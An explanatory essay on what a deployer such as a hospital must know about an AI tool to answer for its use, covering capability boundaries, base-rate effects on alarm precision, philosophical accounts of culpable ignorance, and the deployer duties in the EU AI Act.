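# What a deployer must know about an AI system to be accountable for using it

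## Deployers, and what there is to know about an AI system

A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes, such as a bank, court office, law firm or hospital. EU law formally defines the term and imposes duties on deployers. Even where no statute applies, a deployer has to answer for a decision that goes wrong, though in most cases it did not build the system and cannot inspect how it works. The subject here is what a deployer would need to know to give a decent answer, and where it could learn it.

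Suppose a hospital buys a tool that predicts which inpatients will deteriorate, meaning that they will need intensive care or suffer a cardiac arrest. The tool calculates a risk score from the vital signs and laboratory results in the electronic record, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The company that developed the tool and sells it under its own name is the provider, and the hospital is the deployer. The operator is the individual who works with the system's output, in this case the nurse or doctor who sees the alarm and decides how to respond. The roles can overlap. A hospital that builds its own tool is both provider and deployer, and a doctor in sole practice who subscribes to such a tool is both deployer and operator.

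### Answering for a system

Suppose the tool raises no alarm for a patient who dies overnight. The family, a coroner and a regulator may want to know why nobody came. The hospital's duty to explain itself to them is accountability, which Bovens (2007) defined in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Posting performance statistics on a website is not enough, because no particular forum examines them. Bovens also describes a "problem of many hands", where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to tell who is responsible. In this case, a committee chose the tool, technical staff set the threshold, a ward manager arranged the training and a nurse watched the screen. A court can avoid the problem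 by holding the hospital to account as a single body, whereas a disciplinary tribunal will ask how far one doctor's work met professional standards.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes being answerable for one's conduct from being morally responsible in the sense of being a fitting target of blame. A nurse who ignores an alarm must answer for it, but can avoid blame either by justifying the decision, which shows it was not at fault, or by giving a good excuse, which concedes the fault. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats legal liability, meaning responsibility that the law backs with sanctions, as one part of accountability. A hospital can therefore owe a family a full explanation even if it does not owe them damages.

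Deployers need to know about a system to explain it. The same work lists what actors such as deployers should be able to explain to a forum, including a system's intended use and its potential malfunctions. In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, Loi and Spielkamp (2021) imagine a public-sector recruiter who ranks applicants with a software rating, not knowing that the software is unsuitable for the post she is filling. Asked for her reasons, she says truthfully that the rating looked like the fairest and most accurate method she had time for. Loi and Spielkamp argue that no reasonable questioner should be satisfied with this answer, but that punishing her would not put it right, since her managers pushed the tool on her and trained her badly. A nurse who relies on the deterioration tool for a kind of patient it was never meant for would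 be in the same position.

### Boundaries, failures and contexts

The recruiter did not know about a *capability boundary*, the line between the tasks a system does reliably and the tasks it does not. For the hospital's tool, the line might run between adults and children, or between forecasting a decline six hours ahead and recognising one already under way.

A *failure mode* is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) describes one that hospitals could easily miss, in which a model's score may rest on clues created by the process of care. If doctors order a certain blood test when they are already worried, a model can learn to treat the order as a sign of danger. It will do well on past records, but on the ward it will do worst for the patients the hospital bought it for, those nobody has begun to worry about yet.

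*Context sensitivity* is the change in a system's performance when the population, the setting, the wording of a request or the surrounding workflow changes. The cause can be as ordinary as a new test kit. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a case at Clalit Health Services, which used a model to predict which chronic patients would need hospital care. In March 2023, Clalit switched to a new kit for one blood test, which shifted the distribution of results feeding the model. Clalit's monitoring detected the shift in mid-2023. The test carried little weight in the model, so the episode was a near miss at most. But nobody documenting the model when it was trained in 2020 could have known that the kit would change about three years later.

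### One tool in two hospitals

Buyers commonly see a tool's performance summarized in one or two figures, which do not provide any of these three kinds of knowledge. An average over many cases does not show which cases the tool handles well and which it handles badly. An error count does not show what kinds of errors the tool made. The figures also come from one population, which may be very different from the buyer's.

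A calculation shows the last point. Suppose the deterioration tool has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it raises an alarm for 90% of the patients who will deteriorate, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it raises no alarm for 90% of those who will not. One hospital uses it in a unit for very sick patients, of whom 20% deteriorate. Another uses it on general wards, where 2% do. The table gives the results for 1,000 patients in each setting, and for a test population in which half deteriorate.

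| Share who deteriorate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% | 90% |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 16% | 90% |

In the unit for very sick patients, 200 of the 1,000 deteriorate and the tool catches 180 of them. It also raises a false alarm for a tenth of the other 800, which makes 80. Of 260 alarms, 180 are true, or about 69%. On the general wards it catches 18 patients out of 20, but a tenth of the remaining 980 is 98 false alarms, and 18 true alarms out of 116 is about 16%. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, give the general formula, in which prevalence means the share of patients who have the condition:

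share of true alarms = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Overall accuracy is of little use because it is 90% in every row. On the general wards, a tool that never raised an alarm would be 98% accurate.

Both hospitals received the same document with the tool, and every number in it is correct. A nurse in the sicker unit can sensibly treat each alarm as probably real, but a nurse on the general ward who does so will be wrong five times in six. The difference comes from the prevalence of the disease, which the provider does not know but each hospital knows or could get from its own records. The provider's own tests may be a poor guide. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) write in *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for radiologists, that about half the patients in studies submitted for regulatory approval commonly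 have the disease, because a realistic mix would require very large samples. In the top row of the table, nine alarms in ten are true, a rate that neither hospital will see.

The 2% is realistic. Romero-Brufau and colleagues put deterioration at about 0.02 per patient-day on general wards. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* reports events in 4.6% of 111,346 hospital stays. At that rate, about 30% of our tool's alarms would be true. Because the first figure is per day and the second is per stay, a hospital also has to ask what the provider was counting.

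More sophisticated summary figures, such as the popular AUROC, do not solve the problem. The AUROC is the probability that a patient who deteriorates gets a higher score than one who does not. Romero-Brufau and colleagues compare two illustrative warning scores with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.88. At a workable threshold, the first catches 85% of deteriorations but produces 16 alarms a day per 100 patients, about one in nine of them true. The second catches 70% with six alarms a day, nearly one in three of them true. A hospital with few staff to answer alarms might well prefer the second, despite its lower AUROC. The AUROC can also change with the unit of counting. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUROC of 0.86 by hospital stay and 0.62 by individual prediction for the same model.

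The worked example is also optimistic, because it holds sensitivity and specificity fixed. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* notes that they stay constant only where settings and populations are similar. They can also change with time alone. *Development and Validation of an Electronic Health Record-Derived Prediction Model* simulated how a COVID-19 risk model would have performed as the pandemic went on. The AUROC held up fairly well, but the share of high-risk flags that ended in hospitalisation or death fell from between 15% and 22% to below 7%, and the share of severe cases that the model flagged varied from under 30% to over 50%.

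### Why general-purpose systems are harder to know

The deterioration tool has one task, and a hospital with enough records can check whether the tool does it. The same hospital may use a general-purpose model, which can draft a discharge letter, summarise a record or answer a question about drug doses. Nobody can list all the tasks such a model might be used for. Some of these models run as agents, which carry out a series of actions with other software, such as searching a database and then changing an entry.

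An AI system's ability on one task is a weak guide to its ability on another. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the performance of general-purpose systems "jagged" and cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. Descriptions of what AI can do also go out of date quickly. The report, published in February, listed mathematical problems that need novel insight among the things AI could not solve, and AI systems have since solved some of them.

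In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently AI agents perform. They gave 15 models two sets of tasks, one for a general assistant and one for a customer-service agent, and ran every task five times. They took the success rate p on each task, computed (2p − 1)², and averaged the results. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. Two agents that both succeed 80% of the time can therefore get different scores. An agent that always completes the same eight tasks out of ten and always fails the other two scores 1, while an agent that completes every task four times in five scores 0.36. A deployer can avoid using the first agent for the two tasks it fails, but can't avoid the second agent's failures this way because it fails equally often on every task.

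Rabanser and colleagues found that all the models, which dated from early 2024 to mid-2026, had low consistency, and that overall reliability improved only slightly over that period while accuracy rose considerably. Most of the models coped well with deliberately injected technical faults, but when the researchers reworded each instruction five ways without changing its meaning, the effect on performance varied widely between models. Newer models' stated confidence matched their success rate better than older models' did. On the general-assistant tasks, though, it was no better at separating successes from failures, which an operator would want it to do when deciding which answers to check. The evidence is narrow because it comes from two sets of tasks, each run with a single software set-up, and another set-up could give a different reliability profile.

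AI systems also change. Those 15 models came from three companies in little more than two years, and a deployer who has learned how one model behaves may find it replaced by another. Even when the model stays the same, the databases and tools around it change after testing. How much all this matters depends on whether someone checks the system's output. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful to someone who reviews its work, and unacceptable where its output is the final action.

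### Where a deployer's knowledge comes from

Deployers usually learn about an AI system through documents, training and certification. The typical document is a model card, a short, structured statement of a model's intended use, test results and limits. Training is meant to teach operators when to trust the output. A certificate lets the deployer rely on someone else's examination. The Joint Commission, the main hospital accreditor in the United States, and the Coalition for Health AI have told hospitals in joint guidance to request model cards, train staff for their roles and test tools on local data. The Joint Commission also launched a voluntary certificate in 2026, but it covers the hospital's practices and does not validate any individual tool, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*.

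Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, doubt that many hospitals can do all this. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and small hospitals are more likely to buy off-the-shelf tools and rely on the vendor's claims. Of the hospitals that use AI, 61% had checked a tool's accuracy locally and 44% had checked for bias with their own data. Palmieri and colleagues point out that no hospital re-examines every doctor's competence from scratch, because state licensing bodies do this once for all hospitals, and that AI has no equivalent body.

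Whether the channels give deployers the knowledge they need is partly an empirical question, and the available evidence is of very different kinds. Philosophical argument can work out what a person must know before blame is fair, but finding out whether nurses know it takes other methods. Statutes set a deployer's duties, which a hospital can meet in full without understanding its tool any better. Auditors of model cards can count the missing entries, but the count doesn't show whether anyone reads the rest. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, for instance whether a wrong recommendation leads people into error (automation bias), though they use artificial cases in which no patient is at risk. A trial of training shows what people can do when researchers test them, which may be on the day the course ends. The rules of a certification scheme show what an assessor examines, while any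 claim that certified hospitals are safer needs data on patients. Checks of a system on the wards where it runs come closest to what a deployer needs, but for the reason in the table above, the results may not hold in another hospital. Court cases and incident reports record what forums actually ask and what deployers turned out not to know. Because they start from failures that somebody noticed, they can't show how often failures occur.

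## How much knowledge moral responsibility requires

Philosophers usually hold that a person can be blamed for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about it. The knowledge requirement is called the *epistemic condition*. It matters to deployers because, after an accident, they often say truthfully that they had no idea the system could go wrong in that way. Whether this excuses them depends on what they should have found out beforehand.

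### Acting in ignorance

Ignorance has been treated as an excuse since at least Aristotle, who held in *Nicomachean Ethics* that nothing a person does because of ignorance is voluntary. He listed facts a person might not know, including what he is doing, whom he is acting on and what instrument he is using. One of his examples is a man who wrongly thinks a button covers the point of his spear. A nurse who relies on a deterioration tool to assess children, not knowing that it works only on adults, makes the same sort of mistake.

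Ignorance is only sometimes an excuse. According to Aristotle, mistakes are excusable when people make them because of ignorance and not merely in ignorance. A drunk man doesn't know what he is doing, but the drink explains his conduct better than the ignorance does. Aristotle also observed that lawmakers punish people for being ignorant of things they could have taken the trouble to find out. Much of the modern debate is about that observation.

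The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) distinguishes four things a person may need to be aware of before blame is fair: what they are doing, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives. Awareness here requires less than knowledge. The philosopher Gideon Rosen imagines a man named Dorfman who buys arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic, and poisons his wife with it. Dorfman had no good reason to trust the chemist, so he did not strictly know that the powder was arsenic. But he correctly believed it was, and he is as guilty as any other poisoner. By the same reasoning, a manager who believes on weak evidence that a tool fails on children, and uses it on them anyway, is not excused because nobody had confirmed the failure.

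### Blame for not finding out

Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) gave the modern debate its basic structure. In her example, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes because he hasn't read the journal article that would have warned him. The doctor first fails to inform himself, which Smith calls a "benighting act", and later does harm without realising it. Most philosophers think he is to blame for the harm if he was to blame for not reading the article. A hospital that never tests a tool, and later misses a patient because of it, is in the same position as the doctor.

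Rosen asked what makes the first failure blameworthy, and his answer threatens to excuse nearly everybody. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, reconstructs the argument in ten steps. Its core is shorter:

1. People who do wrong without knowing it are to blame only if they are to blame for their ignorance.
2. Nobody can choose what to believe at will, so people are to blame for their ignorance only through something they earlier did or failed to do.
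3. They are to blame for that earlier failure only if they knew at the time that it was wrong, or were to blame for not knowing, which leads back to step 1.
4. So blame is fair only if, somewhere in the chain, the person did what they knew they should not do.

Philosophers call such an act *clear-eyed akrasia*. For Rosen, the person must judge the act wrong all things considered, so a manager who thinks it wrong to skip a test, but thinks the savings justify it, does not qualify. Rosen also doubts that anyone can reliably tell akrasia from ordinary weakness of will, where people's resolve fades and they persuade themselves that the easier course is just as reasonable. He concludes that we should suspend judgement about blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains that Michael Zimmerman and Neil Levy, who defend similar arguments,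 think people rarely neglect to inform themselves while judging that they ought to.

Moral responsibility does not require people to find out everything they could. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, describes a walker named Ed who strays onto private land. Ed could have looked up the boundaries at the municipal office, but ordinary prudence only requires him to watch for signs, and if he watched carefully and missed them, he is not to blame. Similarly, whether a hospital must test an AI tool on its own patients depends on whether such testing is an ordinary precaution, like watching for signs, or goes beyond what prudence requires, like visiting the municipal office.

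### What a person could be expected to find out

Most philosophers think an argument that excuses so many people is flawed, though they disagree about where. FitzPatrick thinks Rosen exaggerates how hard akrasia is to detect, since people often know they shouldn't be eating another bowl of ice cream and feel guilty while they eat it. He also denies that the chain has to end in a wrong done knowingly. On his account, ignorance is blameworthy if the person could reasonably have been expected to avoid it, given their abilities and opportunities, and failed to because of a vice such as overconfidence, laziness or incuriosity, even if they hadn't noticed the vice.

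Levy objects that it isn't reasonable to expect incurious people to ask more questions, because they see no reason to ask and can't rationally act on reasons they don't see.

Other philosophers think that people can be blameworthy without having a vice or knowingly doing wrong. George Sher describes a mother, Alessandra, who leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. Distracted by a long dispute at the school, she forgets the dog and later finds it unconscious. She meant it no harm, and a wait of a few minutes would have been safe. Many people still blame her. Sher and others explain this by saying that she should have remembered and could have, since she had the ability and nothing serious enough prevented her from using it.

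Alexander Guerrero's reply stays closer to Rosen's view. He argues that people who realise they might be doing wrong can be to blame for going ahead, even if they never conclude that the act is wrong.

### A hospital that never tested its tool

Suppose a hospital starts using the deterioration tool without testing it, and the tool misses a patient whom a test would have shown to be at risk. The hospital's moral responsibility depends on why it didn't test the tool.

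| Why there was no test | Regress argument | Reasonable expectation |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive judged that skipping it was wrong, all things considered, and skipped it anyway | Blame | Blame |
| The committee planned a test, fell behind, and talked itself into thinking the provider's study was enough | No blame | Blame |
| It occurred to nobody that a tool already on the market might need testing | No blame, unless someone had knowingly avoided the question | Blame, if guidance or other hospitals' practice should have alerted them |
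| The hospital had too few records, and looked for outside help without finding any | No blame | No blame for the missing test, but perhaps for using the tool anyway |

The theories differ on the cases in the two middle rows, which are probably the common ones. The figures from Palmieri and colleagues show that many hospitals skip local checks, but not how many of those hospitals thought they should do them.

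The reasonable-expectation view suits deployers better. If blame requires a conscious belief that one is doing wrong, people can avoid blame by not thinking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this objection to several of Rosen's critics. It is especially strong for organisations, because a board could keep testing off the agenda for years. A defender of the regress argument can answer that deliberately avoiding the subject is itself a knowing wrong, but this does not cover a board that has never been in the habit of asking. Levy's objection is also weaker for deployers, because a hospital can employ someone to ask the questions that incurious managers may see no reason to ask.

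Published guidance matters even on Rosen's view, because a committee that has read the Joint Commission's advice to test tools locally can no longer say that the idea never occurred to it. In all four cases, the hospital still has to explain itself to the family, and a court will apply its own test of what was foreseeable.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody may be able to foresee what will go wrong with machines that learn. We normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. But if a machine keeps learning in use, its behaviour changes in ways that neither of them can predict, even in principle. Matthias concluded that it would then be unfair to hold them responsible, and that there is nobody else to hold responsible. Society could give up such machines, which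 he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

The argument covers fewer cases than it may seem to. Many medical tools stop learning before a hospital buys them. A hospital also can't predict which patients a tool will miss, but it can measure how many the tool misses. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough foresight. Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas think a person must have foreseen exactly the kind of event that occurred, while John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini think a more general belief that harm might result is enough. On the general view, a hospital that knows its tool misses one in ten deteriorating patients has foreseen enough to be responsible for the misses. The gap in responsibility is a more serious problem for general-purpose agents, which can take actions that nobody thought to test for.

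*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes two conditions to prevent such gaps. The first requires that at least one person involved in designing or using a system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for those effects. They call this the *tracing condition* because it lets others trace an outcome back to someone who can answer for it. The second requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons.

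The tracing condition is hard to meet because the same person must understand both the tool's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Suppose a hospital's data analyst discovers that the tool misses patients on beta blockers, which slow the heart and can hide a warning sign. The analyst thinks this is the ward's problem. The ward manager accepts responsibility for the patients but hasn't heard about the beta blockers and has no way of finding out. The hospital fails the condition because the knowledge it requires is split between two people.

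### Whether opacity is an excuse

A deployer might say that nobody could have explained how the system worked, and that everyone knew this when they bought it. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) distinguish systems that no human can understand from those that a particular user lacks the training or time to understand. Systems trained on large datasets are usually opaque in both ways.

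A hospital can find out which patients a tool misses without knowing how the tool computes its scores, so not understanding the computation is no excuse for not knowing how well the tool works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they could do so responsibly because they knew its effects on patients.

A deployer who knows that the system is opaque has an even weaker excuse. Guerrero argues that it is wrong to eat an animal while knowing that one does not know whether it has significant moral status. A hospital is in much the same position if it cannot see how a tool works and knows that it hasn't measured the results, because it is knowingly risking other people's safety. A strict defender of the regress argument would still ask whether anyone at the hospital thought taking the risk was wrong.

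Opacity does excuse some failures. If the hospital tested the tool carefully and it failed in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, the hospital was not at fault for its ignorance. The hospital may also have done the best it could overall. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, offers a formal definition under which an agent should first minimise the probability of a bad outcome and then, if possible, the probability of being its cause. The definition is for AI systems but can be applied to a hospital. Suppose that nurses working alone miss 20 of every 100 deteriorating patients. With the tool they miss 10, but they would have caught three of those if the lack of an alert hadn't reassured them. The tool contributes to three misses but halves the total. If the hospital has no better option, it meets Beckers's standard.

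However, the probabilities in this definition are the agent's own beliefs, so a hospital that took them from a sales brochure would satisfy the definition as easily as one that had measured them. The definition therefore also needs an account of culpable ignorance.

### Who in an organisation has to know

Blame often falls on the person nearest to the accident. Madeleine Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), using cases such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, an operator with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation.

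Blaming such operators is a mistake under both the regress argument and its rivals. If nobody told a nurse about the tool's limits and she had no chance to discover them, she did not knowingly do wrong and could not reasonably have known better. Loi and Spielkamp point to one way that organisations make this mistake likely. An employee turned down for promotion may be entitled to an explanation from the personnel department that used a rating tool, but not from the manager who imposed it. The department then has to answer, even though the manager made the important choice.

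Knowledge is most useful to the people with the power to act on it. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) sets out what different roles need to understand when organisations rely on AI agents. An operator needs to know what the system is doing now, whether it is still within its authority and how to intervene. An executive or buyer needs to know which uncertainties the organisation is accepting and which risks it cannot pass on to the vendor. In our hospital, the committee must know the local miss rate and which patient groups the tool has not been tested on, because only it can restrict the tool's use. The nurse must know which patients the tool does not cover and what to do when she is worried about a patient but the tool has given no alert.

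Even this may be too much to expect of the nurse. Like Alessandra, she could know the relevant fact and forget it on a busy night. It would be safer for the hospital to switch the tool off for patients it does not cover than to rely on her to remember which patients those are.

### Acting on partial understanding

Even a well-informed committee will be uncertain whether an AI system is safe. Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, argue that nobody can know this infallibly. Engineers often make a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Such arguments always leave room for exceptions, and AI makes the exceptions harder to anticipate. Developers can't fully specify the behaviour they want, and they may not learn why a neural network produced an output even if they inspect every connection in it. In Kaas and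 Habli's example, a tool that predicts when a patient can come off a ventilator might systematically misjudge patients in Tokyo if its developers trained it on patients at King's College Hospital in London.

Kaas and Habli count a true safety claim as knowledge if people came to believe it through a reliable process. The outcome is therefore a poor guide to fault. A hospital can test a tool thoroughly and still lose a patient through no fault of its own. A hospital that uses an untested tool for years without an accident is still wrong to act as if it knows the tool is safe.

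Two proposals from 2026 concern how to act responsibly with such incomplete knowledge. Dykstra's is mainly about protecting AI agents from attackers, but its six conditions can be applied to a hospital:

- *Bounded scope and explicit assumptions.* The hospital states which wards and patients its evidence covers, and what has to stay the same for the evidence to hold, such as the kit for a blood test.
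- *Inspectable evidence.* Staff can check the results without taking the tool's or the provider's word for them.
- *Assigned responsibility.* A particular person or role accepts the evidence and the remaining uncertainty.
- *Visible unknowns.* The hospital lists what nobody has tested, for example how the tool performs in pregnancy.
- *Actionability.* The people who receive the information can do something with it, such as override the tool or suspend it.
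- *Maintenance over time.* Someone notices when a change has made the old evidence unreliable.

Dykstra suggests measuring *invalidation latency*, the time an organisation takes to recognise that its earlier understanding no longer applies. When Clalit Health Services changed its blood-test kit, the delay was a few months. Auditors could also deliberately change something, such as a setting, and time the organisation's response.

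The six conditions come from argument and illustrative examples, not from a trial, so it is unclear whether hospitals that met them would make fewer mistakes. Dykstra also accepts that any list of unknowns will be incomplete. But a written list with a named owner would make blame easier to assign. An owner who later ignores an item on the list can hardly say they didn't know about it, and may then be blameworthy even under the regress argument. There is good reason to require such a list, because some executives would rather not have one that makes them easier to blame.

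Wood and Rebera put more weight on the character and judgement of the person deciding. By default, they would not deploy an opaque system unless it clearly improves matters. They think judgement is limited and that tiredness and overload use it up, so people should consider an opaque system when they would otherwise run out of the judgement they need. Even then, people who are unsure how the system works should first look for a more predictable one, delegate to other people or try to learn more. If they still have to use it, they should limit when and where it operates and set cautious rules for its decisions. Anyone without a minimal understanding of what mistakes the system might make, and how serious they could be, cannot set sensible limits and so should not use it.

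A hospital could follow this advice by using the deterioration tool on only two wards and only during the day, when a specialist team is available to answer alarms. It could also require nurses to keep doing their routine checks. Limits like these reduce the harm from failures that nobody has identified yet.

Other parts of the proposal fit a hospital less well. Wood and Rebera's main example is a military commander, and they suggest that someone who has delegated tasks to an opaque system should finish the day with almost no judgement left, since otherwise they delegated too much. A doctor in that state would have no judgement in reserve for a late emergency, and tired people may not notice how tired they are. Kaas and Habli imagine a clinician, Clara, who suspects at the end of a long shift that her patient is about to have a heart attack. The hospital's diagnostic system disagrees, and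 Clara, exhausted, gives him a standard treatment and sends him away. Wood and Rebera allow that institutional rules can check individual judgement. A rule requiring clinicians to investigate any suspected heart attack, whatever the system predicts, would have served Clara's patient better than her judgement at that hour.

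## What the law expects a deployer to know

Legislators and judges have to decide whether a hospital is to blame for not testing a tool when testing never occurred to it, even though philosophers still disagree about this. The EU's AI Act sets out in advance what providers must tell deployers and what deployers must then do. Under negligence law, a court decides after someone has been harmed whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have foreseen the harm and taken more care. Some US states have also passed laws on deployers, and the main ones take effect on 1 January 2027.

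Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the 2024 AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the old and new wording together. Most of the duties that matter here apply only to *high-risk* systems. Some high-risk systems are stand-alone systems for purposes the Act lists, such as ranking job applicants or assessing credit. Others belong to products EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and the deterioration tool would normally fall into this second group. A general-purpose model that only drafts discharge letters would usually not be high-risk.

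### What the provider must disclose

Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions for use that deployers can understand. They have to include:

- the system's intended purpose
- the accuracy the provider found in testing and the deployer can expect, with the metrics used, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it
- any known or foreseeable circumstances in which using the system, or misusing it in a predictable way, may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk
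- when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people and what input data it needs
- where applicable, information that helps the deployer interpret the output
- the measures for human oversight, any changes the provider has planned, and the maintenance the system needs

No other article covers as much of what a deployer needs to know. The intended purpose and the results for particular groups help define the capability boundary, and the circumstances that affect accuracy bear on context sensitivity. The article covers failure modes less fully. A provider must say when the system may cause harm but isn't expressly required to describe its typical mistakes, though the article's phrase "limitations of performance" could be read to include them.

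The provider can disclose only what it knows or could foresee. It doesn't know how common deterioration is on a particular ward, so it can't say what share of the alarms there will be true. The words "when appropriate" also give the provider some discretion over whether to report results for groups such as children or patients on beta blockers.

### What the overseer must be able to understand

Article 14 covers the people who supervise a system in use, such as the nurse who watches for alarms. (The Act uses "operator" for providers, deployers, importers and others in the supply chain.) The provider must supply the system so that supervisors can understand its relevant capacities and limitations, notice anomalies and unexpected performance, and interpret its output correctly. Supervisors must also be able to ignore or reverse the output, stop the system, and remain aware that people tend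 to rely too much on automated output.

This covers the capability boundary and, less directly, failure modes. It omits context sensitivity, although an overseer watching for unexpected performance might notice that the tool does worse on one ward than on another. The provider also only has to *enable* understanding, so it can meet the duty with a clear screen and a good manual even if the nurse has never read the manual.

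Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer needs four things to reduce risk, namely the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. They consider the first three together sufficient for moral responsibility, so their knowledge requirement is close to the epistemic condition. An overseer has to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how to intervene and what the intervention would do, but can be ignorant of much else. Article 14 requires most of this knowledge and the power to override. It does less to support self-control, which Sterz and colleagues think a person can lose because the job is too dull to hold their attention. For example, a nurse who knows about automation bias may still be too bored or tired to guard against it.

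### What the deployer must do

The deployer's own duties are mainly in Article 26. It must take measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the instructions, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system based on the instructions. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed may create a serious risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

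A hospital that follows the instructions stays within what the provider says the tool can do. Monitoring can reveal failure modes and changes in performance, and the rule on input data might have led Clalit Health Services to check its new blood-test kit before switching. But Article 26 does not expressly require a hospital to test the tool on its own patients before relying on it, so a hospital could comply for months without knowing the tool's miss rate among them.

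Some deployers must also assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. Article 27 requires this of public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and firms that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance. The assessment must describe how, when and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. The deployer must update the assessment when any of this changes. Since July 2026, the deployer can refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating the same material.

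Of the four articles, Article 27 focuses most on where a system is used, but it requires deployers to identify who will be affected there, not how accurate the system is there. It also leaves out AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product. A public hospital would therefore have to assess its software for ranking job applicants, but not a tool for predicting patient deterioration that counts as a medical device.

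| Article | Who must act | Capability boundary | Failure modes | Context sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Intended purpose; sometimes results by group | Circumstances that may cause harm | Known and foreseeable influences on accuracy |
| 14 | Provider | Capacities and limitations | Anomalies and unexpected performance | Not covered |
| 26 | Deployer | Use according to the instructions | Monitoring and reporting | Monitoring; suitable input data |
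| 27 | Some deployers | Use in line with the intended purpose | Harm that could result | People and processes affected, but not local accuracy |

### When the duties begin

None of these four articles applies yet. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028, instead of August 2026 and August 2027 as originally planned. The dates were postponed because technical standards were late and national supervision was slow to be set up, according to the recitals (official reasons) in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the regulation.

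Systems already on the market when the rules begin will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private hospital that buys a deterioration tool in 2027 might therefore never have to follow Article 26 for that tool. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The Commission can limit Articles 13 and 14 for some regulated products if other EU law protects people at least as well, so the disclosure rules for medical tools may still change.

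### The duty to support AI literacy

Article 4 of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. For now it is the Act's main rule about what a deployer's staff should know. It concerns *AI literacy*, which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

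The original article required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who use AI on their behalf. They must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any particular level of it in any individual. In both versions, the measures must take account of people's knowledge and experience and of the setting in which they will use the system. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply.

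Recital 8 gives the official case for the change. It reports that strict obligations didn't suit every type of organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones, and argues that literacy should be a priority whether or not there are penalties. This is reasonable up to a point. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write menus needs much less training than a hospital, and no employer can guarantee what each employee will remember.

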